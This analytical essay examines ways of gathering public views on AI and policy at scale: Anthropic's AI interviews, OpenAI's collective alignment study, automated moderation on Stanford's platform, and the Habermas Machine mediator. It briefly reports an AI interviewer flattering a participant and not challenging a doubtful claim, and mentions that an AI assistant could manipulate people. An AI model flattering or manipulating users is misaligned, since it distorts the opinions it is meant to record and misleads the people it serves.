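Some of the answers were unwelcome to Anthropic, which had asked for them. Only 15 per cent of respondents trusted AI companies to decide how society develops and uses AI, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. When asked what would make AI benefit humanity, 47 per cent put legal liability for harm among their top three choices. The policy proposals Anthropic describes in the same announcement include mandatory safety tests and a government power to block dangerous systems, but not liability.

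The survey also left a puzzle unresolved. Only about a fifth of the people who worried that AI would leave humans unable to think for themselves would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who didn't worry. Anthropic concludes that the fear is mostly about the future. It's also possible that some of the unworried haven't noticed how much they rely on AI, which a discussion group could have raised with them.

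### Eighty thousand conversations

In December 2025, a pop-up in Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, invited users to talk to Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude instructed to conduct interviews. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries did so within a week, in 70 languages.

*Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a method in which researchers set the goals and edit an interview plan drafted by Claude. Claude then interviews each person in writing for about 10 to 15 minutes, asking the set questions and adapting its follow-ups to the answers. One set question was "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Another was whether AI could develop in ways that went against the person's vision or values.

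At that length, the interviews total 13,000 to 20,000 hours, at least four times the discussion time at Meta's 2023 forum. One human interviewer working 40 hours a week would have needed six to ten years to conduct them and would have had to speak 70 languages.

Claude also sorted the answers, giving each person one main hope, such as more free time, and as many concerns as they had raised, an average of 2.3. The sorting rules affect the results a lot. In one analysis, 27 per cent of people were concerned about unreliability, such as made-up facts. In another, which counted anything substantial they had said about it anywhere in the interview, the figure was 37 per cent. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), Claude rated people's productivity on a seven-point scale, with one point for a loss, one for no change and five for gains. flyingpenguin's blog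 post *Anthropic Says Claude Scores Itself Best Claude* objects that only Anthropic reviewed the scale and the classifiers. The objection is fair, because the company's own product was judging how useful people found AI.

The interviewees selected themselves twice, first by using Claude and then by accepting the invitation. About 47 per cent came from North America and Western Europe. Only about 2,000 of the 80,508 came from sub-Saharan Africa, where roughly 15 per cent of the world's people live. The exercise also fell far short of mass participation, because it interviewed only about one in 100,000 of the world's people, the same fraction as a panel of 500 in a country of 50 million.

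### One fear, two questions

Both exercises covered job losses and the fear that people will stop thinking for themselves, but the figures are far apart.

| Concern | Survey, all Americans | Survey, daily users of AI at work | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job losses | 64% | 54% | 22.3% |
| Weaker thinking | 56% | 46% | 16.3% |

Part of the gap comes from who answered. Americans who use AI at work every day worry less about jobs than other people do, and Claude users probably resemble them. But even those Americans were more than twice as likely as the interviewees to worry about jobs. Nationality doesn't explain the gap either, since the figure for North American interviewees was 24.6 per cent.

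Most of the difference probably comes from the questions. YouGov showed people a list of harms and counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried", the second-lowest point on a five-point scale. The interviewer showed no list, but asked people to describe what they wanted from AI and then think of something that would go against it. Someone who wants AI to do the housework may also fear unemployment but not think of it at that moment.

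The 64 per cent figure is roughly the share of people who recognise the worry when they see it, and 22 per cent is the share who raise it themselves. A company could make the public look alarmed by quoting only the first figure, or fairly relaxed by quoting only the second.

### Does talking to an AI interviewer count as deliberation?

The interviews got people to think about their reasons and drew out answers that a survey listing 20 harms could not have recorded. Many people began by talking about productivity, but when the interviewer asked what that would make possible, they talked about their families. An office worker in Colombia was glad to have cooked with their mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. A lawyer in Israel saved time by using AI to review contracts, but wondered whether they were losing the ability to read contracts without it.

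Researchers are unsure how much the AI's questions contribute. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, cites work suggesting that AI follow-up questions can deepen answers, but finds that the quality of these questions is still unclear. Specialists in interview research, writing for Social Science Space (2026), question whether a model with no lived experience can connect with people well enough to understand their worlds.

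In an earlier trial, however, 97 per cent of 1,250 workers thought the conversation had captured their thoughts well. But people can feel understood and still describe themselves inaccurately. 65 per cent of participants said AI mainly helped them with tasks instead of doing the tasks for them, whereas only 47 per cent of tasks in Claude's usage data were of that kind. The two samples differ, so this is a loose comparison.

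Interviewers also aren't expected to challenge people's views the way opponents in a debate are. In *anthropic research subject #80,508*, an app developer published the full transcript of one of the December interviews. The interviewer asked sensible questions, such as why staying in control of the work mattered to the developer. It also called one answer "a powerful image" and another "beautifully articulated". When the developer argued that quantum computing was far more likely than language models to lead to superintelligence, which many computer scientists would dispute, the interviewer acknowledged the point and returned to an earlier topic. This is only one case, but the interviewer gave the developer no reason to reconsider, and three months later the developer was surprised by how little their views had changed.

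The interviews were civil, which satisfies one of Fishkin and Luskin's five conditions for deliberation. But they provided no briefing or counter-arguments, and interviewees heard nothing from the other 80,507 people. About 12 per cent complained that AI was too restricted and 11 per cent that it was too agreeable and should push back more, but the two groups had no chance to discuss these views with each other.

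Anthropic could tell its AI interviewer to argue the other side, which might turn the interview into the solitary deliberation that Fishkin and Luskin thought new technology might allow. But the interviewer would then influence the opinions it was supposed to record, and any slant would push 80,000 people in the same direction. It would therefore need outside checks, like those on the briefings in a Deliberative Poll.

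### Ranking a chatbot's answers

A developer writing rules for a chatbot needs more specific guidance than a list of worries. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged possible chatbot responses. OpenAI wanted to compare their preferences with its Model Spec, which sets out its rules for how its models should behave. All participants could read English, and about a third lived in the United States.

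Each participant worked through 5 to 20 prompts on contested subjects, ranking four possible answers to each and explaining the ranking. OpenAI had one of its reasoning models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec, which the participants didn't read. The participants agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

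The 80 per cent figure is weaker evidence for the Spec than it looks. If OpenAI compared the answers in pairs, a random ranking would agree with participants half the time. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model had been trained on data about human preferences, so some of its agreement with participants may have come from that training rather than from the rules it was applying.

Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which then went to internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary, reproduces the wording of one change that OpenAI adopted. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content". The new one allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience" and says it can be about a particular politician, party or campaign. Both versions prohibit manipulating a person or group by exploiting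 their characteristics, so the change mostly clarified the rule. OpenAI's release notes for 12 September 2025 list improvements to the Spec based on this public input.

OpenAI didn't adopt two bigger changes. Many participants wanted the chatbot to write more tailored political content, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share also wanted it to write erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had done more work on safeguards.

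OpenAI may well be right about political targeting. But its participants were easier to overrule because they hadn't deliberated. The company could point out that they had judged each answer in isolation, without considering, for example, how allowing erotica might affect children's safety. If participants had heard the case against targeted persuasion and still wanted it, OpenAI would have found it harder to explain its refusal. OpenAI also never showed them the proposed changes, so nobody knows whether they would have approved of the ones it adopted.

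However, deliberation would not have given participants a vote on the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, and a group of people from across the company approves the final text. Public input is one of several sources they consider.

### Criteria in participants' own words

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reports another part of the same study, in which participants said what a good answer should do or avoid. For each prompt, they rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. After cleaning, the data contained about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. For a prompt about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, one criterion was to give arguments on both sides and another was to take a clear, one-sided position.

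Spreading 1,000 people over so many prompts left about 17 for each. On a yes-or-no question, even a random sample of 17 would have a margin of error of about 24 percentage points.

Participants never saw one another's criteria, so each new criterion was rated only by its author. To score a chatbot's answer against the full list, Hitzig and colleagues multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion rated 10 by its author alone has a weight of 10 × 1 = 10, and one that 16 people rated 5 on average has a weight of 5 × 2 = 10. This weighting is far from giving people equal votes, because one enthusiastic author can have as much influence as 16 moderate supporters.

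The researchers also made a shorter list for each prompt, with up to four highly rated criteria that they judged compatible. They warn that this list favours the group's dominant views. In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. Scores based on the criteria predicted the crowd's average ranking better than they predicted individual preferences. They matched the average ranking in about 75 per cent of comparisons, while individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60 per cent of the time.

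Even the short lists contain conflicts. In one invented prompt, a parent asked for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The four criteria required the chatbot to avoid giving personal opinions but also to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. It can hardly do both for a parent whose religion teaches otherwise. If a dozen participants had discussed the list together, one would probably have noticed the conflict, and the group could have argued about what the chatbot should do.

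## Can automated moderation give everyone a place in a small group?

Surveys and AI-led interviews can reach tens of thousands of people because everyone answers alone. Discussion is harder to expand because each group of a dozen or so people normally needs a trained moderator. Software does most of the moderating on the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, the video-meeting website that hosted the six companies' forum on AI agents. Gelauff and colleagues, who developed the platform, count more than 30,000 participants between 2018 and 2025 and list 54 events with at least 100 people each.

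### How the platform runs a discussion

The platform is designed for groups of 8 to 15 people. As participants log in, the software picks them at random to fill one video room after another. They introduce themselves, a recorded voice presents the first proposal, and the main arguments for and against it appear beside the video. The organisers check these arguments in advance.

Each participant's microphone stays off until they click a button to speak. If someone else is talking, they join a queue that the whole group can see. A turn lasts 45 seconds by default, after which the speaker has to go to the back of the queue to continue. Anyone can interrupt for 15 seconds, which pauses the speaker's clock. People mostly use this to report a sound problem or ask for clarification.

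Participants who haven't spoken for about three minutes get a private message encouraging them to join in. A human moderator in a meeting room would have to do this in front of everyone. Some messages suggest an argument from the agenda that the group has hardly discussed. If the whole group is silent for 20 seconds, everyone gets a message.

Any member can call a vote to end discussion of a proposal, and the group moves on if more than half of those who respond agree, with a minimum of two. If a group runs 20 per cent over its allotted time, the software moves it on anyway. In the last 15 minutes, members can each propose a question for the panel of experts. They rank the questions, edit them together and choose two.

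Most of this requires only a timer, a queue and a way of counting votes. AI has the smaller job of transcribing the discussion, tracking which arguments have come up and flagging abusive language. When the AI or another participant flags someone for abuse, the platform polls the rest of the group and passes the result to a human supervisor, who can silence or remove the person. The software doesn't correct false statements or press for agreement, and Stanford's guidelines for human moderators also rule out both.

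The queue gives everyone the same opportunity to speak, but some people use it much more than others. The person who spoke for 18 minutes in Kim's data, which come from this platform, would have needed about 24 turns of 45 seconds. The developers considered a weighted queue that would have shared the time slightly more equally, but they preferred one whose workings participants could see.

### Which human costs remain?

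Meeting online removes the cost of travel, hotels and halls, and automation removes the need to hire and train moderators. Automation also makes moderation more consistent. Alice Siu, the associate director of Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, told the Friedrich Naumann Foundation that some human moderators perform poorly even after a lot of training. Some add their own opinions, which can discourage participants from giving theirs.

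Organisers still have to recruit and pay participants, prepare balanced briefings and find experts who disagree. During the event, a few supervisors follow all the rooms on a monitoring page and can listen in without appearing on screen. Other staff run a helpdesk for people whose microphone or connection fails. The helpdesk is hard to automate fully, because the people who need it most may also find the website hardest to use.

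### Do participants miss the human moderator?

When researchers compared separate events, participants seemed about equally satisfied with or without a human moderator. Gelauff and colleagues cite their 2023 study, which found similar satisfaction on the platform and at an in-person event on a comparable topic. The platform event was a poll on solar power in Tokyo in April 2020, with 157 people in 15 rooms. But the events differed in participants, date and setting, and people may have been unusually glad of a conversation in the first months of the pandemic. Siu and Wakao, in *Effectiveness of Deliberation Using AI-Assisted Online Platform*, compare transcripts from the Tokyo poll with those from a 2012 face-to-face poll. Transcripts show what people said, but the earlier poll was about national energy policy, so any difference could come from the subject.

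A trial in Finland avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to a setting. Grönlund, Herne and colleagues (2024), in *Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista*, describe a Deliberative Poll they ran with the Finnish parliament in November 2023. The 671 participants discussed four citizens' initiatives: a trial of supervised rooms for drug users, the legalisation of cannabis, a lower fuel tax and the abolition of a tax on diesel cars. Some met at a Helsinki hotel and some on Zoom, with the same human moderators working in both settings, and the rest used the Stanford platform.

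| Setting | Participants | Very satisfied | Very or fairly satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel, human moderator | 200 | 70% | 95% |
| Zoom, human moderator | 234 | 46% | 93% |
| Stanford platform | 237 | 39% | 83% |

The 10-point gap between Zoom and the platform has a margin of error of about 6 points, so it is probably not due to chance. Meeting in person mainly turned fairly satisfied people into very satisfied ones, whereas automated moderation left more people less than fairly satisfied. The lack of a human moderator may not be the whole reason, because the platform also imposed 45-second turns and was less familiar than Zoom.

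In Lovio's article for the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament*, Kimmo Grönlund says the setting didn't seem to affect participants' experience significantly. That is too generous, given the results in his own report. People on the platform also tended to rate the quality of discussion lowest, though their ratings were still high.

The setting made much less difference to opinions. Herne and Grönlund report in *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?* that participants in all three settings learned and changed their views in the same direction, with only slight differences in how much their views changed. Across the whole sample, average support for legalising cannabis rose from 4.1 to 5.3 on a scale from 0 to 10, and support for abolishing the diesel tax fell from 6.1 to 4.9. The share of correct answers to eight factual questions rose from 30 to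 56 per cent.

A trial of this size could still miss a fairly large difference. If individual changes in opinion had a standard deviation of 3 points, the comparison between Zoom and the platform would have a margin of error of about half a point, which is more than 40 per cent of the average shift on cannabis.

The trial also can't show how much the discussion contributed, because everyone received the same briefing, could hear the experts and discussed the issues. If the briefing and the experts caused most of the changes in opinion, the choice of moderator would make little difference. The results are good evidence that organisers can automate moderation without greatly changing the outcome of a Deliberative Poll, but weaker evidence that the automated discussions were as good as the others.

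Researchers in Nepal ran another randomised comparison with in-person meetings in May 2025, on agricultural policy. On the platform, 268 people met in 40 rooms for a single 90-minute session. They used audio without video and followed a different procedure at the end. Gelauff and colleagues report that the Finnish findings "mostly hold" in Nepal, despite the greater technical difficulties. This is encouraging, but the phrase doesn't show how large any differences were.

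Because of a software error, the Nepalese participants never saw the private messages that were supposed to encourage quiet people to speak. Between February 2025 and February 2026, the platform recorded these messages as delivered without showing them to anyone. The error also affected the six-company forum on AI agents. If opinions in Nepal changed in much the same way as they did in person, the messages can't have been essential to that change. They may still affect who speaks, which is their purpose.

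### Does an automated discussion change how people vote?

Deliberating before an election is more useful if the effects last until people vote. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues tested whether they do in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*. In September 2021, 962 people from a national American sample used the platform to discuss climate and energy in 104 small groups. The study also had a control group of 661. Participants and the control group answered questions before the event, after it and again in October 2022, shortly before the midterm elections.

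Participants changed their views significantly on 66 of 72 questions, mostly towards doing more about climate change. On many proposals, Republican support rose from around 35 per cent to 55 per cent or more. Democrats became more supportive of new nuclear power plants.

The researchers combined the 27 most divisive questions into a score from 0, the most favourable to climate action, to 10, the least. They then estimated how much further participants moved than members of the control group with the same starting score:

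0.226 − 0.170 × starting score

A negative result means a move towards climate action. The difference was about 1.1 points in that direction for someone who started at 8, but only about 0.1 for someone who started at 2. This brought Republicans and Democrats closer together, mainly because Republicans moved.

The evidence on voting is less convincing. A year later, the researchers asked people how important climate change was to their vote and whether they wanted the Democrats to control Congress. Among people who gave climate the highest importance, participants were 10 per cent more likely than the control group to want a Democratic Congress. Among those who considered it unimportant, participants were 23 per cent less likely to want one. Fishkin and colleagues conclude that deliberation produced more "deliberative voters", people who connect their considered views on policy with their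 vote. Their interpretation is more plausible because ratings of crime and threats to democracy, which the groups hadn't discussed, showed no such pattern.

But people gave these ratings a year after the event, and the event may have affected their answers. Suppose the weekend persuaded some Republicans that climate was very important. The participants who rated it high would then include people whose counterparts in the control group rated it low. Comparing participants with control group members who gave the same rating would then mean comparing different kinds of people, even if the original samples matched perfectly.

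Fishkin and colleagues also estimated how much the event affected voting indirectly, by changing people's worry, beliefs and knowledge about the climate. On a 10-point scale of how important climate was to people's vote, the largest estimated effect was a rise of 0.1. The largest effect on support for a Democratic Congress was about half a percentage point, and several were close to zero. Half a point isn't a large change, though it could decide a close election.

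It is also unclear whether giving climate more weight made anyone a better voter. An election also involves taxes, crime, abortion and much else, but participants had spent the weekend only on climate. They may have learned to judge the parties' climate policies more carefully, or the subject may simply have stayed on their minds. If millions took part in such an event before an election, whoever chose the subject could help one party, even if the briefings were perfectly balanced.

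### What would a million people need?

Stanford designed the platform to let an "unlimited number of participants" talk in small groups at the same time. The largest test so far was a forum that Meta held in December 2022 on bullying and harassment in the metaverse (shared virtual worlds). The 7,863 participants came from 32 countries and spoke 19 languages. They spent an average of 2.4 hours in the rooms, about half of the five hours scheduled for a typical participant.

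The table scales up the forum's figures to a million participants, 127 times as many as the forum had. Room-hours are the total scheduled length of all the group meetings, which is roughly the time that human moderators would have had to work.

| | Metaverse forum | One million people |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms | 890 | 113,000 |
| Participant-hours | 19,060 | 2.4 million |
| Room-hours | 1,736 | 221,000 |

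One moderator working full time would need more than 100 years to cover 221,000 room-hours. But if the groups met over 50 weekends instead of all at once, an organiser would handle 20,000 people at a time, only two and a half times as many as the metaverse forum. They would fill about 1,800 rooms at the forum's average of 11 people per room. If one supervisor could watch 20 rooms, 90 supervisors could replace 1,800 moderators.

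The expert panels are harder to expand. If each room sent two questions, the experts would receive 3,600 every weekend and could answer perhaps 20. The platform can sort similar questions into sets within minutes and choose or write one question for each set. Many participants might therefore hear an answer to something close to what they asked, but hardly any would hear their own room's question.

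Automation saves less money than one might expect from the number of moderators it replaces. The Finnish participants each received €200 for a weekend, so paying a million people at that rate would cost €200 million. Hiring one moderator for every 11 people, at €300 each for the weekend, would cost about €27 million. Lovio quotes the Finnish researcher Kaisa Herne as saying that automated online discussion is considerably less expensive. It is certainly less expensive than meeting in a hotel, but much of that saving comes from meeting online and would also be available with human moderators on Zoom. The stronger case for automation is that few organisers could find and train thousands of competent moderators.

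Even a million people would be only about one in 260 American adults. Involving half of all American adults for 2.4 hours each would take about 315 million participant-hours. More servers could provide the rooms, but 130 million people would still have to give their time.

### Who would fill the rooms?

In Finland, the organisers sent 30,000 randomly chosen people a personal invitation and a reminder, and offered €200. Only 2,333 people, or 7.8 per cent, volunteered. At that rate, finding a million volunteers would take nearly 13 million invitations, more than twice the population of Finland. A holiday such as Deliberation Day might raise the rate by removing the conflict with work, but the Finnish trial already took place at weekends.

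The participants weren't typical in their motives, and quotas for age or education can't correct for that. Their most important reason for taking part was a wish to help develop Finnish democracy, which averaged 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 5. The personal invitation came next, at 4.1, which suggests that a public link to a website would attract fewer people, or keener ones.

The Finnish organisers had almost four times as many volunteers as the 600 places they had planned to fill, so they could choose among them to balance the group by sex, age, education, language and electoral district. An organiser who offers everyone a place cannot do this. Turning away surplus graduates would make the group more representative, but it would defeat the aim of letting everybody in.

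People who accept an invitation may still not come. Gelauff and colleagues originally assigned participants to rooms in advance, but switched to assigning them randomly on arrival because they couldn't predict how many would turn up. This keeps the rooms similar in size but doesn't get more people to attend.

Self-selection would also make the discussions worse. At the online planning meetings in Massachusetts, only 13 per cent of speakers supported the new housing. If software divided such a crowd at random into groups of 11, about 22 per cent of the groups would contain no supporter. Those groups would still see the arguments in favour on screen, but no supporter would be there to defend them.

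## Can an AI mediator combine thousands of opinions?

Automated moderation can keep thousands of small discussions going at once, but someone still has to combine them into one result. AI mediators are meant to do this with written opinions. The best-tested one is the Habermas Machine. Researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, built it and named it after Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports how it performed with groups of about five people.

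### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

Each participant spends five minutes privately writing 10 to 200 words on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Participants never talk to one another. A language model uses all the opinions to draft perhaps 32 statements that might express what the group has in common. A second model, called the reward model, predicts how much each person would like each draft, based on what that person wrote. For five people and 32 drafts, it makes 160 predictions.

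The software turns the predictions into rankings and runs a simulated election. According to Tessler and colleagues' 2026 paper on Fishkin's trilemma, it uses a rule such as the Schulze method, which compares the drafts two at a time. Suppose there are three people and three drafts: A would lower the voting age for all elections, B would keep it at 18, and C would lower it for local elections only.

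| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | A | C | B |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Chloe | C | A | B |

Each draft is one person's first choice, so counting first choices would produce a three-way tie. But Ben and Chloe both prefer C to A, and Amina and Chloe both prefer C to B, so C wins by beating each of the other drafts two votes to one.

Sometimes no draft beats all the others. In a group of seven, A might beat B by 5 to 2 and B might beat C by 5 to 2, while C beats A by 4 to 3. The Schulze method then compares chains of victories, where a chain's strength is the lowest winning vote in it. A's chain to C, by way of B, has a strength of 5, and C's direct win over A has a strength of 4, so A wins. The method also stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which is useful when one model writes all 32.

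The simulated election only decides which drafts people see. Participants then rank a few of the best drafts themselves, and the same voting rule picks the winner. Next, everyone privately writes a critique of the winning statement, and the language model uses the critiques to draft revised versions. Participants rank these and then choose between the original winner and the best revision. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

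### Did it work in small groups?

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, most of them recruited through a crowdsourcing website. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers set up 75 groups of six and made one randomly selected member of each group the mediator. The mediators had some training and were promised a generous bonus if the group preferred their statements, but they weren't professionals. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent.

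The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words on average against 105, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 people judged them clearer and more informative, but found no clear difference in how fairly they summarised the group's opinions or whether they included the minority's view. This trial had no critiques, so it compared first drafts only.

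In three further sets of groups, people preferred the statement revised using their critiques to the original between 64 and 68 per cent of the time. They might have liked it because they had put more work into it, so Tessler and colleagues ran another trial in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine wrote some of the statements without using them. Participants ranked the statements that used their critiques higher than those that didn't.

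The researchers measured agreement within a group by subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's. A three-to-two split scores 20 percentage points, and a four-to-one split scores 60. The average score rose by about 8 points after mediation. One person joining the larger side in a group of five raises the score by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to about one person switching in every five discussions. In the first set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

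People who read and rated each other's opinions, without any group statements, moved no closer together. A good summary therefore seems to bring opinions closer in a way that reading five separate opinions doesn't. Who writes the summary may not matter much, because opinions also converged when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's.

The machine's statements gave minorities in these groups at least proportional weight on average. The researchers used software to place every opinion and statement on a line from agreement to disagreement, then estimated how far each side had pulled the statement towards its own position. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the critiques. Strictly, the increase departs from equal consideration, as Polis's consensus score also does, though only slightly. The measure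 shows a statement's overall position but can't show whether it includes the minority's reasons. A compromise on local elections falls between Amina's and Ben's positions even if it leaves out everything Ben wrote about maturity.

The most realistic test was an online citizens' assembly in April and May 2023, with 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, class and region. They spent three hours on nine questions, still in small groups. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Opinions on Brexit didn't move. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts. However, the assembly heard no experts, so these opinions are less informed than those at the end of a Deliberative Poll.

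### From five people to a thousand

In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues argue that systems like this could help with all three of Fishkin's principles. On political equality, they point out that everybody has one vote in the simulated election and that the software counts rankings, not strength of feeling. An earlier version added up how strongly people favoured each draft, which can reward exaggeration. Designers can also change the voting rule openly, for instance to give a minority more weight. These advantages depend on the reward model predicting everyone's preferences equally well, and it may do so less well for people who write in non-standard English.

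They argue that people's effort doesn't have to grow with the size of the group. A member of a group of 1,000 would write one opinion and one critique, just like a member of a group of five. If 130 million American adults each spent 15 minutes on a question, that would take about 32 million hours in total. This is a tenth of the time they would spend in Stanford's video rooms at the average of 2.4 hours each, though those discussions cover several proposals. Self-selection would still be a problem, since the keenest people would presumably write first.

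The case that the Habermas Machine supports deliberation is the weakest of the three, because the machine doesn't check facts, and ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. Tessler and colleagues suggest adding an AI assistant that answers questions from vetted material and helps people put their views into words, but they acknowledge that it could also manipulate people.

No one appears to have tested the machine on larger groups since 2024. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) doubts that such a test would be feasible, because training a personal reward model for every participant would take too much computing. This objection seems mistaken. According to *habermas machine*, a summary on the website GreaterWrong, the system uses one reward model and gives it a different person's opinion each time. With a thousand people and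 32 drafts, it would need to make 32,000 predictions, which is not a lot of work for a data centre.

Writing a good statement is harder. A thousand opinions at the experiments' average of 65 words come to 65,000 words, about the length of a short novel. Current language models can take in that much text at once, but they may not treat all of it equally. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had several models summarise 1,000 American opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI is changing life. Every model's summaries were less representative of participants who thought they held a minority view than of the rest. These were plain summaries, without an election or critiques, so the Habermas Machine might do better.

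It would also be hard to check that a statement contained no invented opinions, because reading the original opinions would take about four and a half hours. Tessler and colleagues also worry that a model might produce a short, bland statement if it has to win the approval of a very large group.

### A thousand people at tables of ten

They propose solving this by merging opinions in layers. They imagine 1,000 residents discussing a local issue at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine finds common ground at each table, then among the ten tables in each cluster, and finally among the ten clusters. That takes 111 rounds of mediation (100 + 10 + 1), none with more than ten inputs. A million people would need only three more layers. Each step is small enough for a person to check, and participants could look up what happened to their table's statement in later rounds.

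Nobody has tested this yet, and even a table of ten is twice the size of the groups in the experiments. The process could also erase minority views. Suppose each table passes on only its majority's view, and 300 of the 1,000 residents, spread across the tables at random, oppose a plan to close a road to cars. Opponents would outnumber supporters at about five of the 100 tables and tie at about ten more. At the next layer, they would need at least half the tables in a cluster to have any chance. Even if a coin toss settled every tie, a given cluster would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of adopting their view, so the final result would almost certainly omit the view of 30% of residents.

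The outcome would also depend on who sits where. Six people can decide the result at a table, six tables the result in a cluster, and six clusters the final result. An organiser who controlled the seating could therefore let 216 residents (6 × 6 × 6) outvote the other 784. Random seating prevents this kind of gerrymandering, but it is also why the minority is scattered so thinly.

The Habermas Machine doesn't just pass on the majority's view, however, and critiques give a minority a way to keep its view in the text. An opponent can object without any allies, as long as she is in the group. The table below shows why this matters.

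| Minority's share of residents | Tables where it has a majority | Tables with at least one member |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5 in 100 | 97 in 100 |
| 10% | Fewer than 1 in 100 | 65 in 100 |
| 1% | Practically none | 10 in 100 |

With a 30 per cent minority, 97 tables would probably send up a statement that at least mentioned the objection, such as "most of us want the road closed, but deliveries worry some of us", which would give the second layer plenty to work with. A 1 per cent minority, perhaps the wheelchair users who need to be dropped at the door, would appear in roughly one statement per cluster. The machine could easily leave this out as a detail, and there might be nobody at that layer to complain, because the plan doesn't specify who would write the critiques after the first round.

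Small errors would also build up across layers. If every layer cut the minority's weight by a fifth, three layers would reduce it from 30 per cent to about 15. In the experiments, however, revision raised the minority's weight from 29 to 36 per cent, and if that increase were repeated at each of three layers, the minority would have more than half the weight. An organiser could catch both problems by sending the final statement back to all 1,000 residents for critiques and a vote. This would take each resident a few more minutes and restore the equal say over the final text that the layers dilute.

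### Keeping several statements

Minorities are less likely to be left out when a process can produce more than one statement. Generative social choice, an approach by Fish and colleagues, uses a language model to produce a short list of statements and a voting rule to make the list proportional. *Habermolt* describes it as the theoretical foundation for AI mediation because it guarantees representation. For 100 people and five statements, proportionality would mean that any 20 people who share a view can expect a statement that reflects it. The 30 per cent minority in the example would then be sure of having its view on the list.

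A mathematical guarantee of this kind covers the selection of statements. It holds for real people only if the model correctly predicts which statements each person would accept and can find the wording that a group of 20 would have wanted. If the model misreads what wheelchair users wrote, the list can be perfectly proportional according to the model's predictions and still leave them out.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy* notes that the experiment on generative social choice covered 100 people but split them into groups of at most 20, because the model couldn't take in more text. That limit has largely gone. Tessler and colleagues estimate that the amount of text leading models can handle at once grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025. But a list only shows a council the main views, and the council still has to decide about the road.

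Jigsaw has published software that also merges in layers, but it groups the material by opinion instead of by table. It first summarises the quotations behind each opinion, then combines the opinions on each topic, then writes an overview. A minority that makes the same point in 300 different places gets its own summary at the first step, so random scattering does it no harm. Rare views may still be left out, because the software files answers that fit no topic under "Other", a category that final reports often exclude, according to Jigsaw's instructions.

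### We the People

Jigsaw used AI to combine opinions on a larger scale in We the People, a project with the Napolitan Institute, which the pollster Scott Rasmussen founded. Rasmussen's Townhall column, *A 21st Century Declaration of American Ideals*, reports 2,409 participants, with at least five from each of the 435 congressional districts. They discussed freedom and equality online in September and October 2025. Power 107's *AI polling* reports that a recruitment firm selected them to match the country by sex, age, race and political affiliation, and that all were paid.

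Berkness's *AI-Powered Polling Project Seeks to Map American Voices Before 250th Anniversary* (2025) describes the project's three stages. Participants first answered broad questions in their own words, and an AI system asked follow-up questions. They then responded to other people's answers. Finally, they reacted to a map of the group's opinions. Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI* adds that they voted on propositions AI had written from everybody's contributions.

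The Napolitan Institute (2025) reports that participants spent 2,700 hours in total and wrote 1.6 million words. The average participant spent a little over an hour and wrote about 660 words, ten times as many as in the average opinion in the Habermas Machine experiments. In *Jigsaw CEO Yasmin Green on the power of AI in polling* (Albergotti, 2025), Green said that 40 per cent of participants felt heard by their fellow Americans beforehand and 68 per cent did afterwards. According to the institute, 94 per cent felt the conversation had represented them.

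A 28-point rise in feeling heard after about an hour is large, and ordinary polls hardly give people that feeling. But none of these accounts mentions a control group. People might also feel more heard after a well-paid hour of questions from a human interviewer, or after reading what strangers in other states had written. Feeling heard also differs from having an effect, and no government had promised to act on the results.

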